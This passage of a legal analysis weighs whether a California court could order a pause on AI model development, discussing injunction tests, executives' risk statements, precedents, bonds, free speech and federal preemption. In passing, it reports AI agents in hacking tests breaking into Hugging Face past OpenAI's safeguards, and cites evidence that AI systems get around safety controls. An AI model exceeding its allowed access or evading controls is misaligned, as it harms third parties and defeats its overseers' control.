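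A judge would do better to ask which mistake the court could undo. A judge can lift a pause at any time but cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Lifting a pause would not reverse all its effects, though. Researchers may leave, customers may sign long contracts with a rival, and a company that led the field in November may be third when the order ends.

### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced this kind of decision to a line of algebra. A maker of surgical staplers had tried to drop its American distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to continue the arrangement until trial. Posner, writing for a federal appeal court in Chicago, upheld the order. He held that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if

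> P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiffs will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm they will suffer if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendants will suffer if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Harm to other people counts too, on whichever side it falls.

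The decision doesn't bind a California court, and Posner said he was summarising the existing test, not trying to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket". But the reasoning is close to California's. Posner and Bird both cited a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf, which argued that judges should try to minimise the harm caused by their own errors.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the nonprofits have a 30% chance of winning. Without an order, AI agents would do $20 billion of irreparable damage before trial. With an order, the companies would lose $50 billion that they could never recover. The expected cost of wrongly refusing the order is 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 billion. The expected cost of wrongly granting it is 0.7 × $50 billion, or $35 billion, so under the formula the judge should refuse. With the same harms, the nonprofits would need a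 better than 71% chance of winning (50 ÷ 70) to get the order.

Posner's formula depends on the law as well as the danger. Refusing an injunction counts as a mistake only if the plaintiffs turn out to have been legally entitled to relief. If the companies are legally free to build a dangerous model, the harm it does adds nothing to the left side of the formula, however great that harm is. P is therefore the probability that the plaintiffs are legally entitled to relief, not the probability of a disaster. A judge who was convinced of the danger would still have to estimate how likely it is that California law forbids creating it.

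In *Butt*, Baxter limited interim relief to what the plaintiffs would be likely to get at trial. Posner had earlier argued instead that a weak final remedy could strengthen the case for a preliminary injunction, because the trial would then do less to repair the harm. He made an exception for cases where the reason for limiting the final remedy applied equally to the interim one. The nonprofits might want to use his argument, but a San Francisco judge has to follow *Butt*.

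### When a tiny probability decides the case

The calculation changes once it includes the death of everyone on Earth. If a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule, eight billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion. An order that lowered the chance of extinction before trial by one in a million would then have an expected benefit of $80 billion.

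The next table keeps the other invented figures: a 30% chance of winning, $20 billion of ordinary damage and $50 billion of losses to the companies.

| How much the order would lower the chance of extinction | Harm without the order (Hp) | Expected cost of wrongly refusing | Expected cost of wrongly granting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $20 billion | $6 billion | $35 billion | Refuse |
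| 1 in a million | $100 billion | $30 billion | $35 billion | Refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | $820 billion | $246 billion | $35 billion | Grant |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $24 trillion | $35 billion | Grant |

The result changes at a reduction of about 1 in 830,000, which is too small for any expert to measure. At 1 in 1,000, the strength of the legal claim hardly matters. The judge would have to grant the order even if the nonprofits had only a 1% chance of winning, because the expected cost of wrongly refusing would be about $800 billion, against $49.5 billion for wrongly granting.

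The companies could use the same arithmetic. If better AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would cost $300 trillion on the same scale. With a 30% chance of winning and a 1-in-1,000 reduction in the risk of extinction, the expected cost of wrongly refusing the order would still be $24 trillion, but the expected cost of wrongly granting it would rise to $210 trillion, so the judge should refuse. This result depends on an unprovable assumption, as did the earlier one that favored the nonprofits.

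Judges have good reason to distrust this method. If a tiny chance of extinction were enough to justify an order, anyone who could describe a way for the world to end could stop a laboratory, a vaccine programme or a power station. A frightening story would help a plaintiff more than good evidence would. Judges also know that they are bad at distinguishing a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, and lawyers for each side can find a qualified expert who will testify to the number they need.

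But it would be just as strange for a court to ignore a danger because it was so large. A more sensible approach is to consider the severity of the harm only after seeing solid evidence that the danger is real and that the order would reduce it. That would exclude most invented catastrophes, but the judge would still face a hard decision about AI because experts disagree on both points.

### The executives' warnings as evidence

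Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs have unusual evidence that the danger is real, because much of it comes from the people who run the companies. The nonprofits quote the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, and a paper from Google DeepMind. The quotations are mostly fair, but several look weaker in context.

Three of the quotations come from Sam Altman of OpenAI. In a February 2015 blog post he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Later that year he told a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds at least partly like a joke. He made both remarks before OpenAI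 was announced that December. The plaintiffs cite the third quotation, from a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, to show that he prepares for survival because AI might attack people. In the same passage he also mentioned a synthetic virus and nuclear war.

Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, almost nine years before he founded xAI. His 2023 remark that AI could cause "civilization destruction" is more useful to the nonprofits, although he said the probability, while non-trivial, might be small.

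The only statement with a probability is from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2025 put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. As quoted, the estimate has no timeframe and no definition of "badly". The plaintiffs add that the threat includes a large-scale biological attack, but they cite a report of his 2023 testimony to the US Senate for this. A judge should therefore not read the 25% as his estimate for such an attack. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the mildest statement, acknowledging concerns about cybersecurity, biological risks and keeping control of superintelligence without suggesting how likely any of them was.

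The plaintiffs cite the 145-page Google DeepMind paper from April 2025 through an article in *Fortune*. The paper does say that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030. But it uses the words "permanently destroy humanity" to explain the term "severe harm", not to predict it, and most of the paper covers methods for preventing such harm.

Anthropic's statement about insurance is probably the most useful to the nonprofits. On 10 November, two days before the suit, the company amended the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned there that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The statement is recent, and the company made it in a formal filing rather than through an executive's public remarks. It also bears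 directly on irreparable harm. In the surgical stapler case, Posner found the distributor's loss irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and could not have paid damages. If neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay for a catastrophe, damages awarded later would be equally useless.

The companies would answer that lawyers write such warnings as broadly as possible, because investors can sue over a serious risk that the company left out. They would add that a warning that a harm could be uninsurable doesn't show how likely the harm is. Both points are fair, but it would be awkward for Anthropic to dismiss the risk as fanciful in court after telling investors it is serious.

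Under California's rules of evidence, the nonprofits could use some of these statements more easily than others. A court can generally admit a party's own statement against that party, including one by an executive authorised to speak for it. Amodei's 25% would therefore count as evidence against Anthropic, but not automatically against Meta. Altman could not have been speaking for OpenAI before it existed. The nonprofits would also need the original posts, recordings and filings, which are easy to get, because a judge may object to a newspaper's account of what someone said. The complaint alone would not be enough unless someone with knowledge of the facts swore to it.

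If the judge admitted every statement, they would be good evidence that the executives knew of the danger, which would make it hard for the companies to call it unforeseeable. They would be weaker evidence of the danger's size, because they are guesses, and executives might have reasons to exaggerate, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. The statements also offer little evidence of what the order would achieve before trial. A judge could accept Amodei's 25% and still not know how much of that risk comes from the next model, or how much would disappear if five companies stopped for 18 months.

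The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has confirmed, is better evidence for a preliminary injunction than any of the quotations because it was recent, it caused actual harm, and OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent it. Hetzscholdt similarly calls the evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible, but the claims of a threat to humanity's existence speculative.

### Courts and feared disasters

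American judges rarely forbid something only because it might cause harm later. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) gives two main reasons. First, in an ordinary injunction case the facts are fairly clear and the parties disagree about the law, which judges are trained to resolve, but when the harm may never happen, the uncertainty is about future facts. Second, such cases seldom reach a court, because people worried about safety usually turn to regulators, legislators or the police. The second reason is weaker for frontier AI, which so far has few binding rules and no regulator that approves new models.

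Johnson found several exceptions. The strongest for the nonprofits is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway*, a 1946 federal appeal. A coal company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the coal pillars that held up the roof of its mine, and the railway below feared landslides. The two sides called similar numbers of experts, who contradicted each other. The trial judge refused an injunction because stopping the work would cost the coal company a great deal, and a landslide would kill people only if it hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed him. It accepted that the odds were against a disaster, but held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

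That sentence, read literally, would let a judge stop almost anything, but the judges were dealing with a specific danger. They knew which slope might slide, what would make it slide and which trains ran beneath it, and they could remove the danger by stopping one kind of mining in one place. The nonprofits can't identify a danger that specific for a model that doesn't exist yet. They could come closer for agents that run hacking tests on a network with a route to the internet.

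Other judges have accepted the principle but found the evidence insufficient. In 1982, psychiatric patients in New York asked a federal court to stop the city from opening a homeless shelter next to their hospital. According to Johnson, the judge agreed that courts may act against a threat to human life before anyone is hurt, but refused the order because the patients had not proved their case.

The best-known attempt to prevent the end of the world by injunction was a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who sued in Hawaii in March 2008, feared that the collider could turn the Earth into a strangelet, a lump of exotic matter. They also feared that it could create a small black hole that would swallow the planet, or start a runaway reaction through particles called magnetic monopoles. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of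 Energy*, Judge Helen Gillmor (2008) dismissed the case without deciding whether any of this was possible. The only federal law that might have given her jurisdiction required an environmental study for major federal actions. She held that American involvement in the collider was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no vote in running it. She thought the policy debate belonged in the political process.

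A court that moves at its normal pace can easily rule after the event it was asked to prevent. The collider's first beams circulated on 10 September 2008, eight days after the hearing and 16 days before Gillmor's ruling, although high-energy collisions did not begin until 2010.

Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not give him standing, according to the decision reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). They also noted that CERN, the European organisation that built and ran the collider, had never been properly served and was not a party. An order against the American government would therefore not have stopped the collider.

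The AI companies will cite the collider case, but it differs from theirs in important ways. The nonprofits have sued the developers themselves, in a state court with looser rules on standing. AI agents have already caused harm, whereas no collider had ever damaged the planet. Above all, the physicists who built the collider said it was safe. CERN's safety review found "no basis for any concerns" about the particles the collider might produce. The heads of the AI companies have said nearly the opposite about AI. The case still helps the companies on one point, because many AI developers are not parties to this suit, just as CERN was not a party to Wagner's.

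Johnson thought that a judge in such a case could examine how the assurances of safety came about without settling the physics. The judge could ask whether the underlying theory might be wrong, whether the work was careless, whether the experts had been credulous, and whether money or loyalty had influenced them. A judge could ask the same about the AI companies' assurances. These would do poorly on the question of money or loyalty, because the companies pay most of the people who understand their models and earn more if they release new ones. Johnson warned in 2009 that almost every potential expert on the collider had a personal stake, either a career in physics or a fear of black holes. Almost every potential expert on AI has a personal stake too. Johnson named artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might bring the next case of this kind.

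A dispute over genetically altered bacteria is a better guide to what kind of order might survive an appeal. In the early 1980s, University of California scientists planned to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage, which would have been one of the first deliberate releases of a genetically engineered organism. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's group sued the federal officials who had approved the experiment, and in 1984 a judge blocked it and barred the officials from approving any other release of this kind. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeal court upheld the block on the experiment because the officials had not properly assessed its environmental risks, but struck out the ban on other approvals as too broad. The scientists ran their field test in 1987.

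The part that survived covered one identified experiment, rested on a clear legal duty, and would end once the officials had done what the law required. The capability limit is much more like the part that failed, because it covers a whole class of future models, whatever precautions their developers take.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a court went much further, but after a trial. A company had buried hazardous chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with a state permit. The village feared that the ground would sink and that chemicals would leak, burn or explode. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste, and the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a court need not wait for a disaster. One of the justices, Howard Ryan, added that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is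 more severe. His view fits the nonprofits' argument. But he was writing about a known site with known chemicals, and he had the results of a long trial, which a judge ruling on a preliminary injunction would not have.

### What a judge would probably do

On the evidence so far, a judge is unlikely to grant the capability limit before trial. The nonprofits' legal argument is weakest for the practices that the limit addresses, and *Butt* limits interim relief to what they could win at trial. They have not shown how much danger the order would remove in the next year or two, while the companies' losses would start at once. The autonomous-research ban has a somewhat better chance because it would be less disruptive, but its legal basis is no stronger.

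Lawyers appear doubtful about suits of this kind. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* considers whether anyone could use the courts to prevent a disaster that AI executives themselves call possible. An online essay, *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, also considers the bar quite high under American endangerment and nuisance law, but it adds little weight because its author is not a lawyer.

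The companies' lawyers will probably also say that the nonprofits are trying to frighten the court. PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'* reports that Microsoft made this argument to the judge in an earlier suit. Microsoft also argued that the plaintiffs had not identified any harm they had individually suffered. The argument about individual harm would be useful again, but companies whose own leaders supplied the warnings would find it harder to dismiss them as hyperbole.

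A judge who took the danger seriously could issue a narrower interim order, such as one requiring the companies to keep agents off the internet during hacking tests or to notify the court before they train a model above the baseline. Giving notice would be a small burden on the companies and would let the nonprofits return with evidence about a particular model. The judge could also refuse the injunction and bring the trial forward. In the hazardous waste case, the Supreme Court ruled more than two years after the first complaints, and Bird encouraged the trial court to hear the case as soon as possible.

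### The bond

Even if the nonprofits persuaded a judge, they might not be able to afford the injunction. Under section 529 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge who grants a preliminary injunction must require the plaintiff to provide security, usually a bond from an insurance company. If the court finally decides that the plaintiff was not entitled to the injunction, the bond pays for the damage it did to the defendant, up to a maximum the judge sets. The defendant has five days to object that the bond is too small. If the plaintiff then fails to provide an adequate one in time, the judge must dissolve the injunction.

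The judge has to base the bond amount on the harm that a wrongful injunction would probably cause, which for the AI companies could be billions of dollars. A bond company might charge 1% of the bond a year and would usually want collateral for most or all of it. A $1 billion bond would cost $10 million a year, and the collateral would be more than any ordinary campaign group has. A bond covering the $50 billion of losses in the invented example would cost $500 million a year in fees alone.

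The nonprofits could ask for a much smaller bond, arguing that they are acting for the public, have nothing to gain financially and could never bring such a case if the bond had to match the companies' losses. California law lets a judge waive a bond for a plaintiff who is indigent and can't find anyone to guarantee it, but an established organisation with paid staff may not qualify. A token bond could also lead to the injunction being reversed on appeal. In 1991 a California appeal court held that a $1,000 bond was far too small in a trade secrets dispute, and reversed the injunction.

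OpenAI's own pause in training might help reduce the figure. While the pause lasts, the company would have difficulty claiming large losses from an order not to train its most capable models, though it could still lose money on other models.

The size of the bond also affects whether the judge should grant the injunction. In the stapler case the distributor had posted $5 million, and Posner took this into account because money that the supplier could recover later was not an irreparable loss. A bond that fully covered the AI companies' losses would make the order much easier to justify, but the nonprofits couldn't afford it. With a small bond, the companies would bear almost all the loss if the judge turned out to be wrong, and that loss would count against granting the order.

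California's attorney general would not have to post a bond, because section 529 exempts public bodies. If the state asked for the same order under the Unfair Competition Law and showed that it would probably win, it could also argue for the presumption of public harm that helped Imperial County.

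## Free speech, federal law and the limits of a state court

A judge who accepted all the nonprofits' evidence would still have to decide whether a state court should issue such an order, and whether the Constitution and federal law allow it. Most of the companies' objections are much stronger against the capability limit than against a narrow order, such as one that kept agents off the internet during hacking tests. Only a new act of Congress would be likely to block both kinds of order.

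### Whether the choice belongs to legislators

California judges can decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to set complex policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a public hospital district lost money when a middleman between it and the insurer PacifiCare went bankrupt. The district argued that PacifiCare had unfairly passed its financial risk to the middleman. The California Court of Appeal refused to decide how insurers should share such risks because it considered this a matter of "complex economic policy" for the legislature.

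*Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007) would probably help the AI companies more. State law required nursing homes to provide 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day, and the plaintiff accused several homes of falling short. Even with a specific number in the law, the Court of Appeal left enforcement to the state health department, because a judge would have had to work out whose hours counted and then monitor all the homes for years. The capability limit contains no such number, and monitoring compliance would be much harder.

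The nonprofits could reply that the court in the nursing-home case assumed somebody better placed would deal with the problem. The health department already licensed and inspected the homes, while no agency approves frontier models. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), a group of states, New York City and three land trusts asked for a federal judge to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power producers and lower the cap every year. The US Supreme Court likewise left the matter to an agency, ruling that Congress had already given the question to the Environmental Protection Agency.

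The nonprofits could add that judges have long stopped dangerous conduct without a statute that specifically addresses it, as the Illinois courts did with the chemicals buried above a mine. The companies would answer that California's legislature addressed frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. Congress's position is less settled. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do it quickly. A judge could treat that as a reason to protect the public in the meantime or to leave the subject alone.

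The deference objection is weak against the hacking claim. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a judge should not abstain when the task is to interpret and apply a statute. Deciding whether a company broke the computer-intrusion laws is that kind of task, unlike deciding how capable AI may become. The objection could therefore defeat the claims about recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, and probably the capability limit with them, while the hacking claim goes ahead.

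### When code and model outputs are speech

The First Amendment limits judges as well as legislators, so the order would have to satisfy it even though private groups requested the order. The companies would first have to show that the order restricts speech.

They would start with *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a government licence before publishing it online. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one, because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to each other. The panel stressed that it was not protecting all software. The decision is not binding, because the court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and the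 rehearing never happened.

A trained model is harder to describe as an explanation, because even its developers cannot read its numbers the way they read a program. Its answers look more like speech, though courts have not settled that either. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, Google and Character agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit over a teenager's suicide, so an appeal court is unlikely to review her ruling.

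SpaceX's AI division, under its old name of xAI, went further in its suit against Colorado, calling the development of a model an "expressive act", JURIST reports. Colorado's law requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and xAI says it would have to change its training data to match the state's views on fairness and race. The argument has some force against that law, because a company that decides how its chatbot discusses race is making an editorial choice. It has much less force against the capability limit, because using ten times as much computing power to train a model expresses no view, and the limit would let a company give its models any opinions it liked.

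Google, Meta and TikTok recently made a related argument against a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds. A federal judge in the state declined to block the law, finding that the companies had not shown a violation of their free speech rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

### Banning a publication and banning a machine

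A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. A rare exception was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article because mistakenly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His order lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The magazine then printed the article.

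The nonprofits could use the case to show that a large enough danger can justify even a prior restraint. But Warren had a federal statute that expressly allowed injunctions against disclosing nuclear secrets, and the nonprofits have no comparable statute. They would do better to argue that their order isn't a prior restraint at all, because it would restrict building AI models rather than explaining them. Warren stopped a magazine from explaining how a bomb worked, and nobody thought the First Amendment would have protected the magazine if it had tried to build one.

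Two US Supreme Court decisions on public nuisance show how free speech protections might limit the injunction. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the court let New York officials use a nuisance law to close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the law was aimed at the prostitution and not at the books. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), it struck down a Texas nuisance law that let judges bar a cinema from showing unnamed future films because it had shown obscene ones. The nonprofits would compare a break-in by AI agents to the prostitution, while the companies would compare their next models to the unnamed films.

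In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court set out a test that a San Francisco judge would have to consider. Andrew Bunner had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and a trial judge ordered him to take it down because it contained trade secrets. The justices accepted that the program was speech but held that an injunction could still be valid if its purpose was unrelated to the ideas expressed and it restricted no more speech than necessary to serve an important interest. A later court ruled for Bunner because the information had already spread across the internet and was no longer a secret the law could protect.

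On this reasoning, the ban on developing is easier to defend than the ban on deploying. A judge who thought a model's answers were speech could regard a ban on deploying future models as a ban on future speech, which would also deprive customers of that speech. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download comes closest to Bernstein's position. A limit based on tests of general capability would apply regardless of what a model says, but one based on how well it answers questions about biological weapons would partly restrict the information it gives out. The state's reason for restricting that information would be unusually strong, though, so the second limit might survive a stricter legal standard.

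The requirement to restrict no more speech than necessary is a bigger problem for the nonprofits than the label "prior restraint", because isolating agents during tests might prevent break-ins without blocking the release of any model.

### Where xAI v. Bonta stands

SpaceX's AI division is also fighting California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains personal information. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, but a legislative analysis named the Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

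The company argues that California is forcing it to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. Because the summaries help customers choose between models, he thought they were probably commercial speech, which gets weaker protection. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, six days after the nonprofits sued. According to Popular AI, it had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force while Bernal's court waits.

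Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three tests the appeal judges could apply. The company wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling reason and a closely fitted rule. Bernal used an intermediate test. California and its supporters want a lenient test for factual disclosures. In a recent climate reporting case, the same court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the rules on indirect emissions and financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

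A victory for the company wouldn't establish that training a model is speech, because AB 2013 regulates what developers publish. It could do more to weaken the monitoring part of an injunction. A company ordered to report its training runs and test results might object that the court was compelling speech, although confidential reports to a judge are an ordinary part of litigation. The companies might also quote the nonprofits' lawyers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, whose counsel now want something close to the heaviest form of regulation, defended disclosure in its appeal brief as "the lightest touch mode of regulation".

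Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools raises a closer question because it forbids a product rather than just requiring a disclosure. xAI lost in September but had blocked enforcement by early October, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026). The site says only that free speech was the likely ground, so the case is weak evidence of how courts view bans on AI products. Minnesota also singled out a tool for the kind of picture it makes, which the capability limit does not do.

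### Work done outside California

An injunction binds a company wherever it does the work. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, so California courts have power over all four for nearly any claim. Their power over SpaceX is less certain. xAI (2026) gave a Palo Alto address when it filed a US Supreme Court brief in March, but SpaceX, its parent company, is based in Texas, and xAI's largest data centres are around Memphis, Tennessee. If SpaceX now runs its AI division from Texas, the nonprofits would have to connect their claims to what the division does in California.

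The companies would also argue that California can't regulate the whole country's AI industry. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that a state may not control transactions that take place entirely outside it. Courts derive that limit from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. The US Supreme Court read the limit narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa, for example, would have to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The justices upheld the ban, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

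The pork case helps the nonprofits only up to a point, because California had regulated only what people sold within its borders. A farmer could still use small pens for pork sold in Ohio. The capability limit, by contrast, would forbid a company to train a model in Texas even if no Californian ever used it. The nonprofits would reply that the people who plan, start and supervise the training mostly work in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the order would govern conduct in California even when the machines are elsewhere. That is a good reply in the case of Anthropic and OpenAI, but a weaker one for Google, which develops many of its models at Google DeepMind in London.

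The territorial reach of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) may be a bigger obstacle for the nonprofits than the Constitution. California courts presume that the state's statutes don't apply to conduct elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the UCL to unpaid overtime that Oracle's instructors had worked in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to treat them as exempt from overtime. The AI companies could argue that the UCL likewise doesn't cover training runs in Tennessee. The nonprofits would have to prove that a good part of the unlawful conduct itself takes place in California.

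The judge could avoid most of these problems with an order that only barred the companies from offering more capable models to Californians. Such an order would look much more like the pork law, but it would not cover internal tests such as the one that led to the July break-in.

### The executive order and the bills in Congress

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that calls for a single, light set of national rules on AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The Justice Department memo creating the task force makes such challenges its "sole responsibility". The memo lists several grounds, including the claim that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, which *Ross*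 has made harder to prove.

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in April that the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against the state. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had ruled on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department could also file a brief supporting the five companies in San Francisco.

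An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when Congress passes a statute or an agency makes a valid rule under one. This order also targets state AI laws, whereas the nonprofits are suing under a general business statute from 1933. A San Francisco judge could read the order as a statement of federal policy and still apply California law.

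Congress could change that, and several members have tried. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed in June to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader September draft by Senate negotiators, which would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. No preemption statute was publicly known to have passed by early December.

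Whether such a statute would stop this suit would depend on how courts interpreted its scope. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the House draft as covering state laws "related to AI development", and courts have read similar phrases very broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline fares also barred them from using their general consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. Read the same way, the House draft would cover the Unfair Competition Law whenever someone used it to stop AI development.

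Congress can also write a narrower rule. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court let a man sue an engine maker over his wife's death under judge-made injury law, although a federal statute barred states from making their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment. That case would give the nonprofits only limited help, because they are suing under a statute. A clause that expressly preserved general state laws would protect them much better.

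A broad preemption statute could therefore end the whole case, including the hacking claim. The Senate version might also give the nonprofits part of what they want, because a federal agency could block unsafe models and would have more staff and expertise than a state judge.

### Moving the case to federal court

A defendant can move, or "remove", a state case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The usual grounds are that the dispute is between citizens of different states or that the claim depends on federal law. The first ground is probably unavailable here. Even if no plaintiff shared a state with any defendant, a defendant generally cannot use it when one of the companies served with the lawsuit is based in the state where the plaintiff sued. Some defendants try to avoid this rule by removing the case before they are served, and courts disagree about whether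 that works.

The second route is difficult because the federal question has to be part of the plaintiff's own claim. A defence based on free speech, interstate commerce or preemption normally isn't enough. The caption of Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint names only California's Unfair Competition Law. The companies would have a better argument if the nonprofits' case necessarily depended on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the nonprofits could avoid this by relying on California's computer-crime statute for the same break-ins. Under a 2025 US Supreme Court decision, *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, they could also delete a federal claim after removal, and the case would go back to the state court.

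Anthropic has already lost an argument of this kind. Reddit sued it in San Francisco Superior Court for copying posts to train Claude, bringing five state-law claims, including one under the UCL. Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in an order signed on 28 March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She noted that federal judges must reject removal if there is any doubt about the right to it. The move to federal court and back took almost nine months, and a similar delay would help companies facing a limit fixed at the filing date.

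Standing creates a problem for any company that wants to stay in federal court. Federal judges can hear a case only if the plaintiff has a real injury that the defendant caused and a court order could repair, and the nonprofits would find that hard to show. But the party that removes a case from state court has to show that it belongs in federal court. Anthropic or Google would therefore have to argue that the nonprofits had suffered a real injury from AI, and would probably want to deny that injury later in the same case.

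If the judge found no such injury, she or he would send the case back to state court in San Francisco instead of dismissing it. The federal removal statute requires this when a judge lacks jurisdiction over a removed case, and the Ninth Circuit applied that rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), where the plaintiff had no qualifying injury. The nonprofits would then have to meet only California's looser standing rules. Removal could delay any version of the order but is unlikely to defeat it.

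### What a narrower order would survive

| Objection | Capability limit | Order to isolate agents during hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| The choice belongs to legislators | Could be fatal | Weak, since a judge would be applying existing law |
| Free speech | Serious for deployment, weaker for training | Very weak |
| Work outside California | Serious for training elsewhere, especially by SpaceX | Moderate, if the tests run in another state |
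| The 2025 executive order | Not a bar | Not a bar |
| A future preemption statute | Could be fatal | Could be fatal, depending on its wording |
| Removal to federal court | Delay | Delay |

The autonomous-research ban falls between the two. Human researchers could still choose any experiment and publish whatever they found, so the free speech objection would be weaker than it is for the capability limit. But a judge would have to decide how much of a company's research people should direct, and no California statute covers that question.

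## Other lawsuits and bills that would stop or restrict AI development

In September 2026, two months before the nonprofits sought their injunction, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models. The case was against OpenAI alone, and Florida offered the company a way to resume.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though it had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data without their parents' consent. The ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

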